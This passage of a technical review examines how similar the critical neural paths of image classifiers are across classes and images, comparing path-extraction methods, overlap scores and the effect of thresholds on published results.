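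The growing spread in the filters' mean activations across the ten classes shows that filters increasingly respond more strongly to some classes than to others, but it doesn't show how many classes each filter responds to. For example, a filter with a mean activation of 10 on cats and 0 on the other nine classes has a standard deviation of 3, and so does a filter with a mean of 6 on five classes and 0 on the other five. Yu and colleagues normalize their values, which changes the numbers but doesn't remove this ambiguity.

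They also calculated a contribution index for each filter, which estimates how strongly a small change in its activation would alter a given class's output. They present the results for cats and dogs in the eleventh convolutional layer, which has 512 filters, and say that the other classes behave similarly. The filters with the highest activation on a class also tended to have the highest contribution index for it. The three filters with a strong bias towards cats were those with the largest product of activation and contribution index. They are evidence that some filters favour cats, but the three most cat-like filters out of 512 reveal little about the typical filter.

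Finally, they used activation maximization, which starts from an arbitrary picture and adjusts its pixels until a chosen filter responds as strongly as possible. The pictures for the three filters resembled cats. However, the technique shows only one picture that strongly activates a filter. A filter for pointed ears, for example, might produce a cat-like picture but also respond to foxes.

The size of the paths also affects how much they overlap. Yu and colleagues keep about 52 of the 512 filters in each upper layer for each class. Two random selections of this size would share only about five filters, a Jaccard similarity of 0.05, so they would look almost exclusive too. Establishing exclusivity would require counting the filters that two class paths share and finding clearly fewer than five. Cats and dogs may well share more than that if they have features in common.

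Networks can be trained to use separate paths for different classes. In *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) trained networks in which a small module in each layer selects which filters to use for each image. One term of the training objective rewards selections from which a simple classifier can predict the image's class. Another encourages each filter to respond to a specific category. The class differences in these networks result from this objective, so they are not evidence that ordinary training produces them.

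### Similar classes share more

Studies more consistently find that similar classes have more similar paths. Qiu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images with 100 classes grouped into 20 superclasses. They compared 15 classes from three superclasses (vehicles, large outdoor scenes and flowers) and found that paths were more similar within a superclass than between superclasses. They suggest that the method recovers the class hierarchy without using the superclass labels.

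These three superclasses also look very different from one another. Outdoor scenes have wide horizons and flower pictures have brightly coloured petals, so the network may be responding to appearance rather than meaning. The LeNet results weakly suggest the same. The digits 5 and 8 have the most similar paths, at 0.6, and they share similar curves but no semantic relation that would explain the overlap. This is only slightly above the average of about 0.54 for pairs without a 1.

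Wang and colleagues' altered photographs fit this pattern. The tabby cat's gates shifted clearly when the attack's target was "car wheel" but hardly at all when it was "tiger cat". Wang and colleagues also saw a clear shift when the attack had no set target and the network classified the image as "borzoi", a breed of dog. These are only three examples. But they limited their detection experiment to attacks with randomly assigned target classes, because attacks without a set target mostly end in a class close to the original, and they considered the paths of such classes difficult to tell apart.

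More recent evidence comes from vision transformers, which split an image into patches and exchange information between them through a mechanism called attention. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, searched for a path with one neuron in each layer. At each layer, their method adds the neuron that most increases a joint score. The method computes this score by raising all the chosen neurons together from zero to their actual values and adding up the effects on the predicted probability of the label. On ImageNet, images of the same category shared influential neurons, and categories with related meanings had relatively similar paths.

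In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) compared circuits, or sets of connections between a model's larger components, in two vision transformers, ViT-B and OpenCLIP. For each photograph, they used a second version in which software had removed the object and filled the gap with plausible background. They then replaced the signal on each connection, one at a time, with the signal from the version without the object. If the score of the correct class hardly changed, they removed the connection from the circuit.

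The circuits of related classes, such as two breeds of corgi or different weapons, had a higher Jaccard similarity than those of unrelated classes. Shared backgrounds are unlikely to explain this result, because both versions of a photograph have nearly the same background, so a connection that transmits only background information should drop out of the circuit. They remain a possible explanation for the CIFAR-100 result. The circuits varied between extraction runs, even for the same class, so small differences in similarity mean little.

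None of these studies shows how closely path similarity follows semantic similarity. *Routing the Lottery* (2026) compares the Jaccard similarity of two CIFAR-10 classes with the distance between their names in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. It uses sub-networks trained for different parts of the data, but the same test would work for paths extracted from an ordinary network. Gan and colleagues' results suggest that any effect of semantic similarity would be modest in ResNet-18, where the most similar pair of CIFAR-10 classes is only 3.9 percentage points above the average.

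### Connections, weights, neurons and channels

LeNet's 0.5 and AlexNet's 0.36 don't show that AlexNet separates its classes better, because LeNet's figure measures overlap in connections and AlexNet's measures overlap in neurons. If the cat path and the dog path contain the same ten neurons in each of two neighbouring layers but share no connections between those layers, their similarity is 1 by neurons and 0 by connections.

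The measured similarity between class paths can depend on whether it is calculated from connections or weights. Qiu and colleagues extracted class paths from a ResNet at different stages of training and measured their similarity both ways. Early in training, the similarity between classes rose while the density of the paths stayed the same. The paths then became much sparser, while their similarity by connections stayed about the same and their similarity by weights fell.

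The similarity between classes' paths fell when measured by weights but stayed constant when measured by connections. The paths also became sparser, which should reduce the overlap expected by chance. Sparsity may therefore explain part of the fall in similarity by weights, and the constant similarity by connections may mean that overlap increasingly exceeded chance. In the last phase, the density of weights rose slightly while their similarity kept falling. Higher density should have increased the overlap, so this is better evidence that training drives the classes towards different filters.

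*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that the choice of unit affects overlap even more in language models, where it compared circuits for different tasks, such as arithmetic and logic, instead of image classes. In the Gemma-2 models, with one extraction method, circuits made of whole components had a Jaccard similarity of 0.62 to 1.00, and two of the tasks had identical circuits. Circuits made of single neurons scored at most 0.19 in every model tested, except for a pair of closely related question-answering tasks, which scored 0.35 to 0.56. The same model could therefore appear to reuse most of its circuitry across tasks or almost none of it, depending on the unit. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on a convolutional classifier that keeps the images and θ fixed while varying the type of unit.

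## How similar are the paths of two images of the same class?

Two images of one class can have visibly different paths. Wang and colleagues took the ImageNet photographs of a single class, the tench (a freshwater fish), and grouped them by their DGR gates alone. They used agglomerative clustering, which starts with every image in its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. One group consisted of side views of the fish, and another of anglers squatting with a tench in their hands. A third group contained the hard cases, in which the fish had an unusual size or position. Wang and colleagues attribute a drastic change in the path of one photograph in this group to its rotation. The bald eagle images split similarly, into close-ups of heads, single birds perched against a clear background, and one photograph of two eagles in a distant tree.

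All the images in each test have the same label, so the groups must reflect something else, such as pose, framing or background. However, DGR explains the network's prediction, which can differ from the label. VGG-16 misclassifies about 29% of these photographs, and the hard cases are probably overrepresented among them. Some of the hard cases may have unusual paths because the network predicted another class.

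To test the groupings on more than a few examples, Wang and colleagues randomly chose 100 ImageNet classes and clustered each one by several kinds of features. For each class, four online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk then judged which grouping looked more consistent within its clusters.

| DGR compared with | DGR more consistent | Alternative more consistent | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
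| Activations of VGG-16's last pooling layer | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| Gates of the Feedback network | 38% | 35% | 27% |

The Feedback network also learns gates, but it has one for every neuron, about 13 million in VGG-16 compared with DGR's 4,000. For this test, Wang and colleagues averaged the Feedback network's gates over each channel. With 400 judgements per comparison, DGR's lead over the Feedback network is only 12 votes, which could easily be due to chance. Its lead over plain activations is 120 votes, far too many to be due to chance.

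That larger lead may come from the choice of layers rather than from the gates. DGR's list covers all 13 convolutional layers, including the low ones that respond to colours and edges, while the activations came only from the end of the network. The workers judged appearance, so the low layers may have helped DGR. Clustering the activations of all 13 layers would have been a fairer comparison. Even so, the result supports the impression from the tench photographs that paths vary with pose and layout as well as class.

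### Several routes to one prediction

In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) describe this variation with a different kind of path. They run k-means, an algorithm that divides data into a chosen number of clusters, on the activations of each of several layers. An image's path lists the cluster it falls into at each layer, such as 4→0→0→2. Because this path is made of cluster numbers rather than a set of units, it has no density or Jaccard similarity.

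They applied the method to a small convolutional network that classifies celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset as bald or as having black, blond, brown or grey hair. With five clusters in each of four layers, 625 paths are possible, and 10,000 images used 131 of them. The five classes therefore average at least 26 paths each, although the 40 most common paths in the whole dataset cover 93% of the images.

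Two of the paths that lead to "blond" differ only in the first of the four layers. The images on one path show mostly women with dark blond hair against warm, earth-coloured backgrounds, and include several brown-haired people whom the network misclassified as blond. The other path has images of platinum-blond people against black or white backgrounds, with no errors among the images shown. Two paths to "grey" also separate in the first layer. Images of men in formal suits with dark grey hair follow one, and yellow- or pink-tinted images of men and women follow the other.

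These examples are better evidence that a class has several routes than the number of paths is. K-means returns as many clusters as the user requests, even if the images have no natural groups, so requesting more clusters would produce more paths. The same caution applies to a vision transformer that Kroeger and Bindschaedler tested on about 150,000 ImageNet images. They found 28,712 paths for 1,000 classes, so the roughly 150 images in each class are spread over an average of at least 28.7 paths.

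The stability score, called path agreement, is the share of layers in which an image and an altered copy of it fall into the same cluster. In the hair network, random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1 left agreement at 97% or more. At 0.25, agreement fell to 90% and accuracy was 93%. Accuracy is 100% for unaltered images, so it presumably measures how often the prediction stays the same. Shifting the image by up to 5% of its width and height had a larger effect, with 80.6% agreement and 91.1% accuracy. Combining shifts with rotations of up to 10° and scale changes of up to 10% gave 77.4% agreement and 90.4% accuracy.

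The pictures are only 64 pixels wide, so a 5% shift moves a face by about three pixels. The first of the clustered layers has a separate value for each position in an 8-by-8 grid, and these values change when the same face moves. Photographs of two different people differ far more than this, so we should expect their paths to differ even if the network recognises both by the same features. Kroeger and Bindschaedler do not report agreement between different images of one class.

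Images may also share a path for a reason unrelated to the object. In another experiment, Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a network on cats and dogs after pasting a red square onto most cat pictures and a blue square onto most dog pictures. One path contained 4,526 dogs and 52 cats. All but two of these images had a blue square, including at least 50 of the cats. The path was highly consistent within the class, but it tracked the colour of the square.

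### Scores for same-class overlap

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) directly measured the overlap between same-class paths in *On Model Explanations with Transferable Neural Pathways*. They found that earlier methods produce highly variable paths for images of one class. In their view, this contradicts the observation, for which they cite Yu and colleagues among others, that networks contain neurons active only for a given class. But both could be true, because a neuron might respond exclusively to dogs and still be critical only when the dog's ears are visible.

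Lin and colleagues measure this similarity by the average class IOU (intersection over union, also called Jaccard similarity). They compute the IOU for pairs of images of the same class, then average the results within each class and over all classes. They compare their method, GEN-CNP, with DGR, the contribution rankings of Khakzar and colleagues, and simpler selections. The other methods keep the same share of neurons that GEN-CNP keeps on average.

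| Average class IOU, % | AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | AlexNet, ImageNet | VGG-11, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Greedy pruning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Largest activations | 1.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.09 |
| Contribution ranking, value times gradient | 9.85 | 19.01 | 18.71 | 14.97 |
| Contribution ranking, integrated gradients | 10.25 | 19.62 | 18.68 | 17.53 |
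| DGR, gates start at random values | 8.95 | 19.09 | 19.40 | 7.33 |
| DGR, gates start at 1 | 15.64 | 21.72 | 19.36 | 27.38 |
| GEN-CNP | 17.99 | 40.24 | 59.96 | 58.04 |

The zeros for random neurons are puzzling. Two random paths that each contain 5% of the neurons should have an IOU of about 2.6%. To get 0.00%, each path would have to contain fewer than one neuron in 10,000, which is too few for a network to function. Perhaps the actual calculation was stricter than the description and counted only neurons common to all images of a class. The scores are useful for ranking the methods, but comparing them with Jaccard similarities from other studies is risky.

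Another problem with the ImageNet columns is that Lin and colleagues trained and tested the networks on the same images. To save computing time, they used ImageNet's validation images, shrunk to 32 pixels. The networks reached 99.9% accuracy, so they had largely memorised the images. The CIFAR-10 columns are more trustworthy because they come from separate test images. GEN-CNP's lead there is small in AlexNet but large in VGG-11.

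Scores can be low even when the classifier treats same-class images similarly. Lin and colleagues' paths consist of individual neurons, not whole channels. If a dog appears on the left of one photograph and on the right of another, the network may detect both with the same channels but at different positions, so the two paths may share few neurons. The method can also add variation. With random starting gates, DGR's score for VGG-11 on ImageNet drops from 27.38% to 7.33%, although the network and the images are the same.

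### Does the generator find the similarity or create it?

GEN-CNP is a second neural network that learns to predict paths for the classifier. It takes the classifier's activations after every ReLU and repeatedly applies a small convolutional filter to shrink each layer's maps to a common size. A network shared by all layers turns the reduced maps into importance scores. A decoder for each layer then enlarges the scores to the original size and rounds them to 0 or 1, so every neuron is dropped or kept.

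GEN-CNP's training objective, like DGR's, favours small paths that preserve the prediction. But DGR optimises the path for each image separately, while GEN-CNP learns one rule from the whole dataset. No term in the objective explicitly rewards similar paths within a class. The similarity comes from using the same network to select the path for every image. Lin and colleagues designed this network to use class information from deep layers when selecting the path through early ones.

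This design makes the high scores hard to interpret. A generator that read the class from the classifier's last layer and always returned the same stored path for that class would score 100%. It would also satisfy the training objective, as long as each stored path preserved the predictions. Its success would show that one small set of neurons can be enough to classify all dog images, but not that the intact classifier relies on the same neurons for each one.

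GEN-CNP moves in this direction but does not go as far. Lin and colleagues compared its importance scores with the classifier's original activations in AlexNet on CIFAR-10. In all the layers they plotted, including early ones, the scores of same-class images were grouped much more tightly than the activations. They take this as a sign that class information has reached the early layers. The tighter grouping also suggests that the generator supplies at least some of the similarity, because early layers of the intact classifier receive no information from later ones.

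Lin and colleagues tested whether a path transfers between images of the same class. They took a random sample of a class's images, kept the neurons that were critical in more than a set share of them, and used this one path for other images of the class. If the shared neurons matter to the classifier, it should still recognise those images. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet reached 100% accuracy with GEN-CNP's paths, whether the paths came from 60% or 10% of the images.

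However, the intact AlexNet is only 77.46% accurate. Lin and colleagues suggest that the paths remove noisy neurons that mislead the classifier. A simpler explanation is that the choice of path supplies the correct label, since each image is given the path of its true class. A dog path that made the classifier label every image "dog" would score 100% on dogs. Applying the dog path to cat images would show whether this happens, but Lin and colleagues report no such control.

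Transfer accuracy also doesn't depend on how similar the paths are. DGR with random starting gates has the lowest IOU of the four earlier path methods on AlexNet and CIFAR-10, yet its paths also reach 100% accuracy. DGR with gates starting at 1 has a higher IOU and reaches only about 82%. The classifier's confidence in the correct answer is higher with GEN-CNP's paths, but knowing the class in advance could inflate that confidence as well.

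The ImageNet results are less favourable. With every method, accuracy fell to nearly zero once a neuron had to be critical in more than 30% of a class's images to be kept in AlexNet, or 40% in VGG-11. If GEN-CNP's IOU of about 60% is a pairwise average, a typical neuron in one image's path should also be in about three quarters of the others, so many shared neurons should survive these cut-offs. Accurate classification evidently also required neurons that only a minority of the images share.

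### Same class compared with different classes

A within-class score means little without a between-class score from the same method at the same density. GEN-CNP has an IOU of 0.40 between the paths of single images of the same CIFAR-10 class in VGG-11. Gan and colleagues used a different method and found an average similarity of 0.61 between different CIFAR-10 classes in ResNet-18, but they compared class paths merged from thousands of images. The two scores therefore don't show that images of the same class have less similar paths than images of different classes.

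Lin and colleagues do not report the IOU between images of different classes. A generator that returned the same path for every image would score 100% on their measure. Their plots give some evidence that their generator does not do this, since the importance scores of different classes are further apart than the original activations in two of the three layers they discuss.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, provide the missing comparison. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the predicted class's output value backwards over the neurons so that the relevance in each layer adds up to that value. In each layer, they select neurons in descending order of positive relevance until the selected neurons account for more than a share α of the output. Because α applies to every layer directly, losses do not accumulate across layers as they do with the effective path's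 threshold.

They took 100 correctly classified images from each class, computed the Jaccard similarity of two paths in each layer, and averaged it over the layers. The table shows the results for the α they chose for each network, which was between 0.7 and 0.9. The chance values are approximate because they come from the average density, and differences in density between layers would raise them.

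| Network and images | Density | Chance | Different classes | Same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network, MNIST | 12.8% | 0.07 | 0.391 | 0.628 |
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 20.9% | 0.12 | 0.232 | 0.486 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 17.9% | 0.10 | 0.320 | 0.671 |
| AlexNet, SVHN (house numbers) | 23.0% | 0.13 | 0.300 | 0.478 |
| VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | 41.1% | 0.26 | 0.322 | 0.549 |

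In all five networks, paths are more similar for images of the same class than for images of different classes, by 0.18 to 0.35. In VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, two paths of equal size would share about 80% of their neurons for images of the same class and 48% for images of different classes. This is good evidence that image paths depend on class, although starting each path from the predicted class's output may create part of the gap. Paths of different ImageNet classes overlap little more than random paths do, while paths of different MNIST digits overlap nearly six times as much as random ones.

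*Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network* (2024) offers a similar but weaker comparison, based on the routes of pixels through VGG-16. It used six images from each CIFAR-10 class and found a statistically significant difference between classes (F = 2.98, critical value 2.08). If each image counts as one observation, class accounts for about 35% of the variation, compared with 15% for random groups of this size. The main routes of six frog images coincided in some early layers, but in one of these layers the shared feature map corresponded to the background.

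Xie and colleagues also looked for several routes within a class. They used k-means to group the images in each class by path into four or seven clusters, depending on the network.

| Network and images | Same cluster | Different clusters, same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network, MNIST | 0.708 | 0.381 | 0.391 |
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 0.524 | 0.260 | 0.232 |
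| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.703 | 0.316 | 0.320 |
| AlexNet, SVHN (house numbers) | 0.524 | 0.298 | 0.300 |
| VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | 0.546 | 0.331 | 0.322 |

The paths of two images from different clusters of one class are about as dissimilar as those of two images from different classes. Xie and colleagues conclude that a network can use different decision logic for the same class. Among the handwritten fours, for example, one cluster consists of digits that look like nines.

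Some separation is inevitable, because k-means puts similar paths together. More surprisingly, similarity between clusters drops to the level of different classes, but this may involve only a few images. In the MNIST network, the average for all pairs in a class is 0.628, much closer to the same-cluster value of 0.708 than to the different-cluster value of 0.381. If every pair counts equally, about three quarters of the pairs must consist of two images from the same cluster. With four clusters, this requires one cluster to hold about 87% of the class. The same calculation gives 89% to 96% for the CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks.

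On this reading, a class has one main route and a few exceptions. But the ImageNet figures don't fit it. The average for all same-class pairs (0.549) is slightly higher than the average within clusters (0.546), which is impossible if both averages cover the same images and weight every pair equally. Xie and colleagues may have given small clusters the same weight as large ones. If so, we can't infer the cluster sizes from these averages. The number of images in each cluster would show whether a class typically has several common routes or only one.

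## How much do thresholds and extraction settings change the path?

Researchers choose settings that determine how large a path can be, and nearly every published overlap score comes from a single setting. For the effective path, the main setting is the coverage threshold θ, the share of a unit's value that the kept inputs must supply. Two groups chose θ = 0.5 for reasons other than the overlap between classes. Qiu and colleagues chose it because it saved storage and extraction time without making their detector of adversarial images less accurate. Gan and colleagues chose it because it gave their own detector the best accuracy of the three values they report.

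### Raising the coverage threshold

Unless inputs tie, raising θ can only add units to an effective path. The method ranks a unit's inputs in the same order at every θ, so the inputs it keeps at 0.5 are also kept at 0.9, and the same holds in every layer below.

The overlap between two paths, however, can rise or fall as θ increases. Suppose channels 1 to 4 contribute 5, 3, 1 and 1 to the "cat" unit on a cat picture, and 5, 1, 3 and 1 to the "dog" unit on a dog picture. With θ = 0.5, both paths are {1} and their Jaccard similarity is 1. With θ = 0.8, the paths are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, and the similarity falls to 1/3. With θ = 1, both paths contain all four channels and the similarity is 1 again.

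We would therefore need to measure the overlap at several thresholds, but no published study seems to do this for effective class paths. Instead, both groups report how well their detectors worked at different values of θ.

Gan and colleagues' detector scored 0.86 at θ = 0.1, 0.94 at 0.5 and 0.91 at 0.9, apparently with AlexNet and ImageNet. The score is the probability that the detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing would give 0.5. Gan and colleagues attribute the rise to the additional important neurons that a higher θ captures, and the later drop to class paths that overlap more and so are harder to tell apart. Their explanation for the drop is plausible, since larger paths share more units by chance alone, but it is untested because they report the similarity between class paths only for θ = 0.5.

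Qiu and colleagues varied θ from 0.1 to 1.0 against a single attack. Their detector worked almost equally well from 0.5 to 1.0 and worse at 0.3 and below. They may have found no drop at high θ because their detector receives a separate similarity score for each layer and a second set of scores from a trace that starts at the runner-up class. Gan and colleagues' detector receives only one overall score per image. The drop Gan and colleagues found is also only 0.03, and they give no margin of error.

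At θ = 0.3, Qiu and colleagues' paths were about a tenth as large as at θ = 1.0, yet detection was only slightly worse. A change in path size this large matters far more for the overlap between classes, so detection accuracy is a poor guide to how θ affects that overlap. Two random paths have an expected Jaccard similarity of 0.005 if each contains 1% of the network, and 0.053 if each contains 10%. A measured similarity of 0.05 would therefore be ten times the chance level for the smaller paths, but no higher than chance for the larger ones.

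### Overlap at four thresholds

Xie and colleagues provide the closest thing to an overlap curve. They compared image paths at four values of α, the share of the predicted class's output that the selected neurons in each layer must account for. Values of α and θ are not interchangeable, because only the effect of θ accumulates from layer to layer. Each cell of the table gives the Jaccard similarity for images of different classes, then for images of the same class.

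| Network and images | α = 0.7 | α = 0.8 | α = 0.9 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network, MNIST | 0.347 / 0.577 | 0.391 / 0.628 | 0.453 / 0.676 | 0.563 / 0.745 |
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 0.232 / 0.486 | 0.418 / 0.565 | 0.380 / 0.644 | 0.620 / 0.865 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.222 / 0.865 | 0.260 / 0.609 | 0.320 / 0.671 | 0.561 / 0.783 |
| AlexNet, SVHN | 0.300 / 0.478 | 0.365 / 0.545 | 0.461 / 0.632 | 0.754 / 0.783 |
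| VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | 0.322 / 0.549 | 0.416 / 0.608 | 0.558 / 0.709 | 0.979 / 0.999 |

The values rise steadily from left to right except for two entries, 0.418 for the 12-layer network and 0.865 for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.7. Both look like misprints, since changing one digit in each, to 0.318 and 0.565, would restore the pattern.

With those corrections, the gap between same-class and different-class similarity varies by less than 0.02 for α between 0.7 and 0.9 in four of the five networks. Over the same range, the similarity between different classes in AlexNet rises from 0.300 to 0.461. An overlap score is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold, but images of one class still have more similar paths than images of different classes under moderate changes of α.

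At α = 1 the gap almost disappears in the last two networks, falling to 0.029 on SVHN and 0.020 on ImageNet. Xie and colleagues conclude that very wide paths cannot show how the decisions on two images differ. This fits the SVHN network, but the ImageNet figures are misleading because each path there contains on average 98.8% of the neurons in a layer. Two such paths can't have a similarity much below 0.976, even if they omit entirely different neurons. The similarity is 0.979 for images of different classes, so they appear to omit mostly different neurons, and 0.999 for images of the same class, which appear to omit almost the same ones.

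This is clearer after correcting for chance. If we convert the averages to Kuncheva's index, assuming paths of equal size, the gap grows from about 0.38 at α = 0.7 to 0.84 at α = 1 on ImageNet, but shrinks from 0.24 to 0.05 on SVHN. The conversion is rough because it starts from averages over layers and image pairs, but the contrast between the two networks is large.

Xie and colleagues chose α for each network by looking for the narrowest path that still contained the important neurons. To test a path, they set all neurons outside it to zero and counted how many predictions changed. In VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, 12.1% changed at α = 0.7, 1.5% at 0.8 and 0.1% at 0.9, so they used 0.9. On ImageNet, between 12.5% and 13.9% changed at all three values, falling to 0.2% only at α = 1. They still used 0.7 there, presumably to keep the paths narrow. Their ImageNet paths therefore omit neurons that affect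 about one prediction in eight. Preferring narrow paths also favours settings in which the paths of different classes overlap less.

### Fixed cut-offs, shorter traces and hand-set widths

One of Gan and colleagues' less computationally demanding methods compares each contribution with a fixed number φ, instead of keeping a fixed share of the total. The size of the path then depends on how strongly the network responds to the image. Suppose φ is 2 and four channels contribute 5, 3, 1 and 1, so the first two enter the path. If a paler copy of the image halved all four contributions, only the first channel would enter, and the two paths would have a Jaccard similarity of 0.5. A coverage threshold would give both images the same path. Gan and colleagues report that detection accuracy follows a similar trend with φ as with θ, but they give no figures.

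Researchers can also stop the trace before it reaches the first layer. In AlexNet, Qiu and colleagues found that tracing beyond the last three layers did not improve detection for any attack except randomly generated images, which needed a fourth. In ResNet-50, ten layers were enough. The shorter trace reduced extraction time per image from 1.43 to 0.43 seconds in AlexNet and from 68 seconds to less than one second in ResNet-50. It also omits the lower layers, where detectors for edges and colours serve many classes, so its overlap score would probably be lower than the full path's, even though the network's computation is the same.

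Yu and colleagues set the width of their class paths by hand, at 10% of the filters in each upper layer, and warn that a smaller share can cause a "catastrophic accuracy drop". They report no results for larger shares, so their claim that class paths are almost exclusive applies only to that width. It can't hold for every width, because two classes that each keep 60% of a layer's filters must share at least 20% of the layer.

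### The penalty and the cut-off in DGR

In Distillation Guided Routing (DGR), the penalty γ determines how much a channel must influence the prediction for its gate to stay open. Wang and colleagues set γ to 0.05, which they describe as a balance between performance and sparsity. They report no results for other values.

The best γ also depends on the length of the run. With the published learning rate of 0.1 and the usual form of momentum, the penalty alone lowers a gate by about 21.4 × γ in 30 steps. A gate that starts at 1 and has no influence on the prediction can close in that time only if γ is at least 0.047. It closes at step 18 with γ = 0.1 and at step 29 with the published value of 0.05. With γ = 0.04, it would still be at 0.14 when the run ends. If we then counted every gate above zero, the path would include nearly all the channels that do nothing, and any two images would have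 almost the same path.

A higher cut-off would remove those channels, but it would also change how much the paths of different images overlap. Suppose a layer has four channels, with gates of 1.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0 for one image and 1.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.6 for another. With a cut-off of zero, the paths are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 3, 4}, and their Jaccard similarity is 0.5. A cut-off of 0.5 leaves {1, 2} and {1, 4}, with a similarity of 0.33. A cut-off of 1 leaves {1} for both images, with a similarity of 1.

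Wang and colleagues describe the cut-off only as "some given value", although their diagram of the method includes every gate above zero. Khakzar and colleagues instead keep a fixed share of neurons, so the paths they compare are the same size.

### Paths that contain the whole network

DGR falls back on the whole network if no step preserves the original top prediction. This should rarely happen, because the first step barely changes the gates.

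A similar outcome is more likely when only the early steps preserve the prediction. If the prediction changes at step 20 and never changes back, DGR returns the gates from step 19 or earlier, when a gate without influence is still at 0.44 or higher. With a cut-off of zero, the path again contains almost every channel.

These full paths inflate the average overlap. Two full paths have a Jaccard similarity of 1, however different the images are. The similarity between a full path and an ordinary one equals the ordinary path's density, which averages 0.135 in VGG-16. Suppose one image in ten has a full path and pairs of ordinary paths overlap at the chance level of 0.072. The average over all pairs is then 0.093, nearly 30% above chance.

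Ordinary paths from one class might have a similarity of 0.40, and the same share of full paths would lower the average to 0.36. Full paths therefore raise low scores and reduce high ones, which makes classes look less distinct than they are.

Class paths are more vulnerable. If a class path includes every channel that is critical in at least one image, a single image in which all channels are critical expands the class path to the entire network. Two classes that each contain such an image would have identical class paths.

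Wang and colleagues report an average path density of 13.51% with a spread of 4.19 percentage points, which limits how many images can have had a full path. If the spread is the standard deviation across the 50,000 images, at most 0.23% of them, about 117, can have had one, because a larger number would have produced a larger spread. So few full paths would hardly affect an average over pairs of image paths. But at that maximum rate, a class path merged from 1,000 images would have about a 90% chance of including at least one.

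### The same answer from a different sub-network

Khakzar and colleagues object to DGR on more fundamental grounds, arguing that a small sub-network can give the same answer as the full network without being the part that originally produced it. They call DGR's goal the pruning objective, after the practice of removing unneeded parts of a network. This objective compares only the outputs, so it doesn't measure what each neuron did before the others were removed.

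For example, suppose the "cat" unit has a value of 10, with 6 from an ear detector and 4 from a fur detector. A third neuron could supply the whole 10, but it is inactive because a fourth neuron suppresses it. If we remove the fourth neuron, the third becomes active, and we can then remove the ear and fur detectors without changing the output. This solution scores better on the objective because it needs one neuron instead of two, even though that neuron contributed nothing to the original output.

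To demonstrate the problem, Khakzar and colleagues designed an algorithm that searches for such solutions. It scores each neuron by its value times the gradient, as in contribution ranking, removes the neuron with the lowest score, recalculates the scores and repeats. Inactive neurons score zero and would normally go first, but the algorithm removes only active ones. As it removes these, some of the inactive neurons become active and replace them.

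Khakzar and colleagues applied the algorithm to VGG-16 and 1,000 ImageNet images. Of the 10% of neurons it selected, about 69% had been inactive in the intact network. This shows that a sub-network can satisfy the pruning objective even if most of its neurons did not contribute to the original output. The algorithm deliberately protects inactive neurons, so the 69% figure does not estimate how often ordinary methods go wrong.

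### Where the gates start

The starting values of DGR's gates affect how far it departs from the original computation. Wang and colleagues start every gate at 1 and do not discuss the choice. Khakzar and colleagues compared this with random starting values between 0 and 1. When the gates started at 1, about 8% of the selected neurons had been inactive in the intact network. Random starting values moved the paths further from the originally active neurons.

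Initializing the gates randomly changes the network's computation before optimization begins. For example, if a neuron computes 2a − 3b and both inputs are 1, its sum is −1 and it is inactive. Random gates of 0.9 on a and 0.4 on b raise the sum to 0.6, so the neuron is active from the start. If all gates start at 1, the search begins with the intact network and gradually moves away from it.

Random starting values also differ from image to image, which adds variation unrelated to the images. This would help explain why Lin and colleagues found much less overlap between same-class paths in VGG-11 on ImageNet when they started DGR's gates at random values.

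The 8% figure may not apply exactly to DGR as Wang and colleagues use it. They attach one gate to each channel, while Khakzar and colleagues describe a gate for every neuron. A channel is inactive only if it is zero at every position in the image, which is less common than a single neuron being zero, so the share of inactive units in a channel path is probably lower.

### Do different methods select the same neurons?

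Khakzar and colleagues also measured the Jaccard similarity between the paths that different methods extract from the same image. They included DGR with both kinds of starting values, their deliberately misleading algorithm, and two versions of contribution ranking. One version multiplies each neuron's value by the gradient and ignores the sign. The other uses integrated gradients, which averages the gradient as the values rise from zero to their actual level in 50 steps. This approximates the Shapley value more closely.

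The paths from integrated gradients were more similar to DGR's when DGR's gates started at 1 than at random values. Among the methods based on the pruning objective, only DGR with gates starting at 1 stayed close to the contribution rankings. This result is the best reply to the critique, and Khakzar and colleagues themselves use it to explain why Wang and colleagues obtained meaningful paths.

The result held when Khakzar and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20% and with 1% of the neurons. At both levels, every method based on the pruning objective selected some neurons that had originally been inactive, and only DGR with gates starting at 1 overlapped with the contribution rankings. The choice of method therefore changes an image's path. Khakzar and colleagues did not compare images of the same class with images of different classes, so their results don't show whether the method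 also changes the gap between classes.

The two contribution rankings agreed more closely towards the final layers, partly because the output is a weighted sum of the values in the last hidden layer, so both methods calculate the same contribution there, apart from the sign. The first method ignores the sign, so it ranks a neuron that lowers the cat score by 4 above one that raises it by 3, while the second ranks it below. In earlier layers, later ReLUs can switch on or off as integrated gradients raises the values from zero, so the average gradient can differ from the gradient at the final values. Comparisons of classes in the earlier layers are therefore more likely to depend on which ranking we use.

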